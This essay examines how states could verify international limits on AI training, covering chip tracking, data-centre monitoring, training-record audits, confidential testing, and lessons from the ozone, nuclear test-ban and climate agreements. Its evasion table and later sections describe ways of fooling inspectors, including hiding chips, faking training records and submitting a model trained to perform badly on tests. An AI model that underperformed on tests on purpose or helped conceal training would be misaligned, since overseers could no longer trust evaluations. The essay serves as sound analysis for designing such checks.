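Suppose several states agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's law, to train a model unless inspectors can test it. A company with 10,000 AI chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, can perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in total. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips, it would take about 29 days.

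Either version is hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a price of $30,000 for a leading NVIDIA chip. At that price, 10,000 chips cost $300 million and 100,000 cost $3 billion. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes, and needs large cooling equipment. Many people also know about such a project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254.

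A company could attract less attention by using only 1,000 chips, but the training run would take almost eight years. Putting 500 chips in each of 20 ordinary-looking buildings would work better. Each building would draw only half a megawatt, and the run would still take 290 days if the connections between the buildings did not slow it down. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will learn to spread training out like this with little loss of efficiency.

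States could look for violations in several places:

| What states could observe | What it reveals | How a state could evade the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Who is able to train a large model | Smuggle chips, or fail to declare old ones |
| **Data centres** | Where large numbers of chips are running | Split the chips among small sites, or disguise a large one |
| **Power use** | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Hide a secret job behind a declared one |
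| **Training records** | Which data, code and amount of computing produced a model | Falsify the records or leave some out |
| **Test results** | What a model can do and how well its safeguards hold | Submit a different model, or train one to do badly on the test |
| **Staff reports** | Violations that the equipment missed | Tell only a few closely watched people |

Chips are the most promising of these to track, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Chips and chip-making machines have dominant suppliers, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

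Chips already in use are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so intelligence agencies could surely find more. But the 10,000 chips in the example are only one in 2,000 of the world's stock. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, and a single site with 10,000 chips would use about 10 megawatts.

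Inspectors can sometimes check a chip's location without visiting it. One method in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) measures how quickly a chip responds to a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from the server. The chip's owner can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer as long as the chip itself responds. The method is new but much less intrusive than on-site inspections, which are well established.

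### Why a limit on training becomes less useful

Even a perfect count of training operations would become less useful to inspectors each year, because algorithms improve. If a better algorithm needs a quarter of the operations to produce the same abilities, the example run needs only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. It would then be legal, and 2,500 chips could finish it in 290 days while drawing about 2.5 megawatts. The parties could lower the limit, but they would then have to find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of an agreement do. They also find that the eight proposals they compare focus more on monitoring known data centres than on finding unknown ones.

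A limit on training also does not cover what happens afterwards. Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents can do more when given more computing power for a task, so a model trained below the limit may still acquire a dangerous ability when somebody runs it on a large cluster. Somebody who steals a model's weights, or downloads published ones, can skip the original training. An agreement would therefore need rules on how developers use large clusters and how they protect weights.

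Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to deal with better algorithms directly by proposing an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. This closes one loophole but requires much more intrusive checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would scan everything people ask AI models, and every answer, for signs of forbidden research. The software would still miss research in small secret data centres.

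Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a particular ability out of everyone's hands indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most capable systems while governments prepare defences. This more modest goal seems more realistic, and it means a limit could be useful even if it worked for only a few years.

### Six layers of verification

The proposal by Baker and colleagues covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Developers would declare their large clusters and what they do with them. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

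- The developer really did what it declared.
- The declared work followed the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large job.
- The developer has no undeclared clusters.

A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these the inspectors check worst. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters, the state will hide a cluster and face a 30% chance of detection. Baker and colleagues therefore look for separate layers of verification that can each establish all four points, so that one layer can catch what another misses. They do not say how many years each layer would take, so the times in the table come from Harack and colleagues.

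| Layer | How it works | What is ready and what is not |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in AI chips** | The chips keep signed records of the code and data they process | Some leading chips have basic features, which are probably not secure enough. New ones would take several years to spread |
| **Network taps** | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange | Perhaps several months to build and install, but nobody has a complete method for analysing the data |
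| **Power meters and other sensors** | Inspectors compare measurements with the declared work and repeat parts of it | Perhaps several months to build and install, but the estimates are still too rough |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon, with uncertain reliability |
| **Staff interviews** | Inspectors look for contradictions between accounts | Could start soon, with uncertain reliability |
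| **National intelligence** | States spy on each other's projects | Already in use, but other states cannot easily check the findings |

Security features in the chips would give inspectors the most detailed view, but a state would have to trust records produced by its rival's own hardware. Such features can also be broken. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certificate. If inspectors found a flaw that software could not fix, replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

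Network taps and sensors avoid this problem because both sides can examine a separate, simple device. But "several months" is probably optimistic for the strongest taps. Baker and colleagues write that these would require new versions of the hardware next to the chips, and that precise checks might need millions of devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes an easier option, monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This cannot help with undeclared data centres.

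Developers save copies of a model during training, so inspectors can check a training record by picking random stretches between two saved copies, repeating them on trusted chips and comparing the results. If a developer has faked 5% of the stretches, repeating 60 of them will expose at least one fake 95% of the time. But a developer could also join the records of two genuine runs to make a forbidden model's training look permitted. If only one stretch in 10,000 contains the join, the same 60 checks will find it 0.6% of the time. Inspectors would therefore also need quick tests of every stretch, such as a test for sudden jumps in the model's weights.

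Power meters have a different weakness, which is that electricity use gives only a rough idea of how fast chips are working. A chip can run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of its maximum speed. If inspectors can estimate the work done at a site with 100,000 chips only to within 10%, a state could hide the output of 10,000 chips there. That would be enough to complete the forbidden run in 290 days without building a secret data centre.

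Whistleblowers could expose such a run without any new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informer. If each person who knows about a violation independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the inspectors have a 95% chance of hearing about it when 300 people know, but only an 18% chance when 20 people know. The 1% is an assumption chosen for illustration, and the chance would be much lower in a country that imprisons informers. Developers will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the programming, which will leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

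A small state that gathers little intelligence of its own could rely partly on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has good reason to expose the other's cheating. It would still have to decide whether to believe an accusation it could not check.

### Detecting cheating without exposing secrets

States may refuse an inspection because it would reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to show enough to assure a rival that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. If no form of monitoring meets both conditions, the states keep arming even though they would both prefer a deal.

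In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections could help because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, as War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts.

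The problem could be worse for AI. The same data centre might train a commercial model one week and analyse satellite photographs for an intelligence agency the next. Inspectors who saw enough to rule out secret training might also learn what the agency was looking for. Unlike missiles, models can also be stolen by copying their weights, which inspectors might be able to do during a visit.

A check can reveal whether a state complied and very little else. Harack and colleagues describe how this might work. During training, equipment in the developer's data centre computes a short code from the data and program, and the developer gives this code to the other state. The code does not reveal the data, but any later change to the data would produce a different code. The developer then loads the full records into a neutral data centre that both states built and guard together. Computers there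 confirm that the records match the code, test whether the training followed the rules, and release only the result.

If each test gives only a yes or a no, 1,000 tests release at most 1,000 bits of information. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 trillion bits, so nobody could steal it through the test results. Parts of the technology already exist. According to Baker and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has tried out confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software.

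But even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a valuable secret, such as whether a model helps choose military targets. The state under inspection will therefore want to read the tests in advance, while the inspectors will want to keep some of them secret so that nobody can prepare a model to pass. The neutral data centre would also be a major target for spies, and Harack and colleagues list its security among the problems that still need research.

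A system that reported only that a state had failed a check would also produce results that are hard to act on. The accused state would probably blame faulty equipment, and its accuser could not produce the evidence without exposing the secrets the system was meant to protect. War on the Rocks warns that domestic opponents of an agreement could use such doubts to demand stronger checks, which would expose more secrets.

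The reply is therefore convincing in principle for commercial data centres, but much less so for military ones. Exempting military sites would be simple, but it would let a state move its forbidden training there. Harack and colleagues suggest that states keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could visit without seeing anything else of value. This would cost little if governments planned new sites that way, but a lot if they had to move existing ones.

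The states could also agree to a less demanding commitment. War on the Rocks considers requiring each side to declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, without limiting their size. Each side could continue developing AI but would be less likely to surprise the other. The agreement would appeal most to states that expect any lead to be temporary. A state that thought a secret lead could bring lasting dominance would have little reason to sign.

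### What experts could settle before negotiations

A technical group could resolve many smaller disputes before diplomats meet. It could start by agreeing on how to count the operations in a training run. Training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, so one state might count 9 × 10²⁵ operations while another includes the repetitions and counts 1.2 × 10²⁶. Under a limit of 10²⁶, the two states would disagree about whether the run was a violation. The group could also decide which chips to count, and have specialists try to cheat each monitoring method to measure how often it misses a violation or raises a false alarm.

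States also need rules for responding to ambiguous results. Baker and colleagues list possible responses that escalate from a request for clarification to a temporary shutdown of a computing cluster and then to partial penalties. Governments would find it easier to agree on the order of these steps before any of them had been accused of a violation.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) emphasises turning broad goals into claims that somebody can check. For example, "No company may release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until two institutes have tested its hacking ability" is much closer to a checkable claim than "Advanced models must be safe". The paper has both Chinese and Western authors, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU's scientific panel. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN Secretary-General's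 Scientific Advisory Board has also published a brief on what verification could establish, including how developers trained a system and whether they tested its safety properly.

Experts cannot decide how much uncertainty a government should accept. For example, no scientist could have shown that three inspections a year were too few and seven were enough.

Rival states could do some of the research together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* compares the risks in four areas of safety research and concludes that work on verification methods and shared protocols is suitable for cooperation. Tests of whether models can help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are more sensitive, because the tests can reveal what a government knows about such weapons.

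Verification is a natural subject for joint work because neither state would install a monitoring device that the other had designed alone. But specialists who look for ways to defeat a device may learn how to break into data centres, and either side could keep quiet about a flaw to exploit it later. Simple devices with published designs would reduce the risk of concealed flaws, since outsiders could look for them too.

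Little of this research was under way when the two main proposals appeared in 2025. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they list were getting little or no attention. They mention grants for related hardware of $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million in 2025, which falls short of the "serious effort" on which the five-year estimate depends. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the US government to speed up work on verification technology.

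The United States has a reason to develop tools for verifying an AI agreement even if it never signs one, because the same tools could show whether exported chips have reached prohibited destinations. But China may distrust tools that the United States first developed to enforce export controls against it. Chinese engineers will probably need to help design them from the start if the two countries are ever to use them in an agreement.

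## How expert work fed agreements on ozone, nuclear tests and climate

Scientists have helped rival governments reach agreements before. Seismologists from both sides of the Cold War spent 20 years designing and rehearsing a way to detect nuclear explosions before states adopted a ban on them in 1996. Other experts helped governments phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The IPCC has been at least as thorough on climate change, but governments have acted on its findings much less.

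### Ozone: a modest treaty that parties could tighten

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments wanted to know how much ozone the world would lose if companies kept making CFCs.

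The ozone projections came from incomplete models. Haas (1992) notes in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that the stratosphere has at least 240 relevant chemical and photochemical processes, and that most models covered 150 or fewer. The results also depended heavily on guesses about future CFC sales. The projected harm to health was 90% greater if emissions grew by 2.5% a year than if they grew by 1.2%.

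In May 1985 British researchers reported large springtime losses of ozone over Antarctica, which the models had not predicted. Scientists were still arguing about the cause when 24 countries signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs based on a disputed forecast. Research aircraft were flying through the ozone hole that month, and their results, which pointed to chlorine from CFCs, came out two weeks after the signing.

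The Protocol's parties must review its controls against new evidence at least every four years, using assessments by expert panels. They can then tighten the schedule for any chemical the treaty already covers without negotiating a new treaty. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the clause, under which such a decision binds every party and normally takes effect six months after official notification. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, so a state can be bound by a limit it voted against. Under a change agreed in 1990 and published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, that majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others.

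The parties used this clause almost at once. The table shows how much CFC an industrialised country could use each year, as a share of its 1986 level, leaving aside some exemptions.

| Year | Schedule of 1987 | After the 1990 London meeting | After the 1992 Copenhagen meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1995** | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| **1997** | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| **2000** | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The London decision, reproduced in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), states that the parties acted on the basis of the panels' assessments. Atmospheric scientists could tell the parties how much chlorine was too much, but the technology panel had to judge whether refrigerators could be built without CFCs. Many of its specialists worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. In 1989 the panel judged that industry could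 give up nearly all use of the main CFCs by 2000. The specialists had an obvious conflict of interest, but they also knew when a rival was exaggerating the difficulty of switching.

### Did the scientists cause the ozone agreement?

Haas interviewed more than 35 people and concluded that an "epistemic community", a network of specialists with shared beliefs about a problem and its remedy, influenced the timing and strictness of the controls. He considered the community's influence on the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, its most important achievement because it changed the situation for every other government and company.

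It is difficult to decide who belonged to the community. A chart based on Haas's work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Molina and Rowland but also Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. If negotiators count as members, the community influenced the negotiations almost by definition. Participants have also written much of the history, and they may overrate their own part. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), for example, presents a collection written by people who were closely involved.

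Companies and costs offer a rival explanation. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that ozone depletion was better suited to a technological solution than most environmental problems, which gave companies a central role. DuPont could hope to sell the substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country adopted them. On those figures, the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma. The Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so staying out became more costly as more countries joined.

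The events of March 1988 suggest that the science still mattered. On 4 March DuPont's chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The prospects for substitutes can hardly have changed in those three weeks. Substitutes and low costs probably made a phase-out possible, and the scientists' findings help explain why it came so soon.

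### The 1958 Conference of Experts

Experts on nuclear tests had to answer the narrower question of whether states could detect violations of a test ban. They met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scientists came from eight countries, but Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, describes the conference as effectively a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West.

The two sides disagreed about the meeting's purpose. Richards and Zavales write in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) that the Soviet government saw it as a formality before an inevitable treaty and included a senior diplomat in its delegation. The American government wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible, and sent scientists with a few junior diplomats to observe.

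The experts quickly agreed that they could detect tests in the atmosphere and the ocean. Deep underground tests were harder to detect because their only signal was seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts had data from just one contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada.

The size of the network depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a network based on Penney's plan. With that network, 20 events a year by the Soviet estimate, or 100 by the American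 one, might still need an inspection. The experts could not agree on who would decide when to inspect.

President Eisenhower proposed formal talks the next day, but the estimates did not last. In October 1958 the United States held more underground tests, two of which gave useful seismic data. In January 1959 its negotiator told the Soviet side that the network would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, estimated that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like a five-kiloton explosion. Albert Latter of RAND then calculated that a state could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300 by exploding the bomb in a huge cavity.

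Soviet officials refused to consider the new data, saying the Americans had not used the type of seismometer specified in Geneva. They were also outraged that a country supposedly seeking a ban was studying how to evade one. When experts met again in late 1959, they could not write a joint conclusion and attached separate Soviet, British and American statements to their report.

The revised estimates were further from the truth than the first ones. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 of the ambiguous earthquakes were in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the right number was about zero. One reason was that American experts had applied a formula from Nevada to the whole world. They believed that a seismic magnitude of 4.75 meant an explosion of about 20 kilotons. At what became the main Soviet test site, the relation was *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*, where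 *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons, so a magnitude of 4.75 meant only 2.5 kilotons. In 1960 both sides were willing to accept 4.75 as a limit for underground tests, which would have restricted the Soviet Union far more than either realised.

In 1963, after years of argument about inspections, the three powers settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which left underground tests legal. States could detect most of the banned tests from outside, so the treaty contains no provisions for verification.

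The experts' doubts help explain that gap, but there were other causes. Fallout had frightened the public, and moving the tests underground was enough to deal with it. The Cuban missile crisis had made both leaders want an agreement quickly. American military chiefs supported the treaty only if a large underground programme continued. Richards and Zavales think the Senate might have rejected a complete ban even with an agreed number of inspections. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

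Treating an estimate based on one explosion as settled was a mistake. When new data changed the estimate, the correction looked like bad faith. If the experts had published a range and a date for revising it, as the Montreal Protocol later did with its reviews, the Soviet government might have found the new data easier to accept.

### Twenty years of practice for the 1996 test ban

The failure of the talks led to better science. In 1959 an American panel recommended that the government spend about $18 million a year on seismology, which had been getting about $0.7 million, and the government largely did so. Researchers found that when an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves are, on average, more than six times as large. By the late 1960s they could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted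 in 1963.

In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out what an international system for monitoring nuclear tests would need. The group was responsible for questions about stations, communications and data centres, but did not have to say whether a test ban was desirable or how much risk of cheating a government should accept. Experts from the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries kept meeting through the 1980s, when a complete ban was unlikely.

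*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts how the group also tested its ideas in three global trials. In the first, in 1984, stations exchanged short summaries of the signals they had recorded. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged the recordings themselves over faster links. The third began in January 1995 with a prototype data centre in Virginia, and more than 50 countries took part. By the time it ended in 2000, the centre had catalogued 99,212 seismic events, and its software was being moved to the treaty organisation in Vienna.

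Of the three cases, expert work entered an agreement most directly in this one. Under the mandate for the treaty talks, which the Acronym Institute quotes, negotiators were to take the group's work into account, and they built the seismic part of the treaty's monitoring system on it. But the group had been ready years before governments were. The end of the Cold War made a ban possible. A 1995 conference on whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave leverage to states without nuclear weapons, and the chair of the test-ban talks had hoped to finish by then, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996).

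The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but it has not entered into force. By August 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026). The treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

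The monitoring works even though the treaty is not in force. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in 2026 that more than 90% of the planned 337 facilities were ready. Russia operates 32 of them and has kept sending data since it revoked its ratification. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect, so about 250 experts were rehearsing one in Namibia.

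The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945. The network does not fully explain this decline, because several nuclear powers had stopped testing before the treaty existed. It also does not guarantee that the pause will last. In late 2025, both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing.

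### Why stronger agreement on climate led to weaker action

An IPCC report came before each of the main climate agreements. The first was published in 1990, two years before the UN climate convention. The second preceded the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and the fifth preceded the Paris Agreement of 2015. Governments drew on the science to set their goals, and in Paris they promised to keep warming well below 2°C.

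Governments were much less willing to bind themselves to emission cuts. The Kyoto Protocol set limits only for industrialised countries, the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left that agreement for the second time in January 2026. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were over 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990, although scientists had become steadily more certain that people were causing the warming.

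The main reason is that knowing the cause of a problem does not settle who should pay to solve it. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide and one country suffers a tenth of that. If the country acts alone and only for itself, it will pay up to $10 to avoid emitting the tonne. If scientists then find that the damage is really $200, the country will pay up to $20, which is still only a tenth of what the cut is worth to the world. Fossil fuels also supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, so the costs of cutting emissions reach nearly every voter, whereas few people noticed when their refrigerators stopped using CFCs.

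The case of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) supports this explanation. These gases replaced CFCs in many products and do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut them by at least 80% by the late 2040s. The climate science was the same as for carbon dioxide, but relatively few companies made HFCs, some of them had alternatives to sell, and governments already had a treaty and a technology panel that suited the problem.

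Carbon dioxide emissions have become easier to cut as substitutes for fossil fuels have improved. The cost of solar power fell by around 90% between 2010 and 2023, which has probably done more to make governments willing to act than any further increase in scientific certainty.

### What AI shares with each case

Where agreements worked, states could usually give up the banned activity and keep most of what they wanted from it. They could still make refrigerators without CFCs. After 1963 they continued to develop nuclear weapons using underground tests, and by 1996 the leading nuclear powers had enough data and computing power to maintain their arsenals without test explosions. The content of an AI agreement therefore matters at least as much as the quality of the evidence behind it.

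| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nuclear tests | Carbon dioxide | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pace of change** | Years | Years | Decades | Months |
| **Producers** | A few dozen companies | A few states | Nearly everyone | A few companies, but anyone can copy published weights |
| **Military value** | Low | High | Low | High |
| **Substitutes** | Ready within a few years | Underground tests, then simulation | Expensive at first, now often cheap | Available for some risky practices, not for the most capable models |
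| **Observability** | Air samples reveal emissions | Explosions send out signals | Fuel records and satellites | Large data centres are visible, but abilities are not |

The most obvious difference is pace. The London adjustments took just over eight months to enter into force after the parties agreed to them. At the growth rates the UN Panel gives, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double or quadruple in that time. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals for treaties that would regulate models above a certain amount of training computation. Under one proposal, the parties would review the limit at least once a year, and other researchers suggest every couple of months. The proposed limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, so experts would have a lot to settle before anyone could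 adjust a limit.

An adjustment clause would still be worth copying, since without one countries would have to negotiate and ratify a new treaty for each change. Scholefield and colleagues want to go further and let a network of AI safety institutes pause the development of a model that fails its audits. That would be faster than a vote, but governments would have to accept more. The United States voted against a UN panel that has no power over anybody, and it is hard to imagine the country accepting a limit that others could tighten against its will.

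The small number of producers is more encouraging. If Haas is right, the ozone experts had to persuade only one government and one company, whose decisions changed the choices of other governments and companies. For AI, experts would have to persuade the United States, China and perhaps ten companies. But a model, unlike a CFC factory, can be downloaded, so one developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights can undo the restraint of all the others.

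AI has no general substitute comparable to the replacements for CFCs, because a company that stops training more powerful models cannot offer its customers something else that does the same work. Specific safeguards are more like CFC substitutes. If a developer found a cheap way to stop hidden instructions from taking over programming assistants, it could profit from a rule requiring every company to have such a safeguard, much as DuPont could profit from a phase-out of CFCs. Its engineers could also tell a panel what the safeguard costs, as industry specialists did for CFC substitutes.

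The activities covered by the older agreements are easier to observe than AI capabilities. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. The scientists needed only air samples, which a country cannot stop its neighbours from collecting. An AI model's ability to hack a power company leaves no such trace until someone tests or uses it, and the methods for checking data centres are still unfinished.

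Some specialists reject these models for AI. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House argued in 2023 that nuclear governance is the wrong blueprint. One good reason to agree is that inspectors cannot weigh software as they can plutonium, and it costs almost nothing to copy. Bengio has rejected the IPCC's practice of having governments approve the summary. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by contrast, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed an expert commission that would draw on the IPCC and the ozone assessments, though they warned that research on advanced AI was thin and that governments might politicise the commission's work.

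These objections are strong against copying a whole institution but weaker against borrowing part of one. The most useful part may be the Group of Scientific Experts' practice of testing a monitoring system before any treaty required it. The UN Panel could not do this under its present mandate, which covers neither experiments nor military uses. The network of AI safety institutes already runs joint tests and could try out verification methods. But China is not a founding member, and the seismologists' trials were convincing partly because the Soviet Union took part. An AI group would also have to work much faster because the technology it studies keeps changing. The seismologists spent most of their 20 years waiting for governments, but the earthquakes they studied did not change in that time.

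## Where governments now cooperate on AI safeguards and where they refuse

In the second half of 2026, governments opened a UN forum on AI, signed several declarations and promised to warn each other of serious incidents. None of these commitments limits how capable a model may become or lets one state inspect another's data centres. The table shows the main channels for cooperation as of early December.

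| Channel | Members | Promises | Legal force and enforcement | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UN Global Dialogue** | All 193 UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | To exchange views on AI governance | None | One meeting and a summary by its co-chairs |
| **Bridgetown call** | The UN Secretary-General and Barbados, addressing all states | None yet; it asks for a framework within a year | None | A request for talks |
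| **Paris Call** | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | Outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents | Voluntary | More signers since the launch |
| **Council of Europe convention** | European and other states that choose to join | AI that respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on states that ratify it, once enough have; they report to each other | Signatures since 2024 |
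| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | 29 signatory countries, led by China | Cooperation on AI innovation | A founding agreement, with no announced power over developers | Signatures in July 2026 |
| **US-China dialogue and incident channel** | The two governments | Talks on risks and benefits, and warnings of incidents | Political promises, with no penalty | One confirmed meeting |
| **Shenzhen understanding** | The American and Chinese presidents | Human involvement in military decisions | Oral, with no known way to check it | None that outsiders can see |
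| **Autonomous weapons talks** | Governments that take part in UN arms talks in Geneva | To draft rules within two years | Undecided | A decision to start drafting |

### The UN Dialogue and the Bridgetown call

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later counted more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that just after the meeting they gave a figure of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, which may have been an early count. Even on the higher figure, at least 30 UN member states sent no delegation.

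The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The co-chairs' summary is closer to the governments' view, emphasising the divide between rich and poor countries and calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills. Putting capacity-building first is understandable, because a ministry with nobody who can test a model gains little from a promise that its tests will match everyone else's.

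The United States, which had voted against the UN Panel in February, took part at a low level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among policy specialists later that month. Some of the specialists saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. They also found it odd that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, when the UN Panel's members serve until 2029. Unless governments extend the Dialogue, the Panel will keep writing reports after the forum for discussing them has closed.

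The UN and Barbados hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes and universities attended, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report. Guterres asked governments there for a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to develop it within a year. allAfrica (2026), which carries the UN's own news report, says he asked them to "begin discussions", which would be much easier.

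Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. It would give countries a structure for building their own safety bodies, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Guterres wants governments to use common terms, make their assessments of AI comparable and share what they learn from serious incidents (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). The network of AI safety institutes already works on comparable tests, but most UN member states do not belong to it.

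These aims are modest and sensible, but it is less clear what independent overseers would do under a framework without rules. Perhaps they could do something new by publishing which governments report their incidents.

A year is also very short by UN standards, given how long governments took to set up the UN Panel. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments. He has said he will advise his successor to pay special attention to the control of AI, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

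### Voluntary declarations and one treaty

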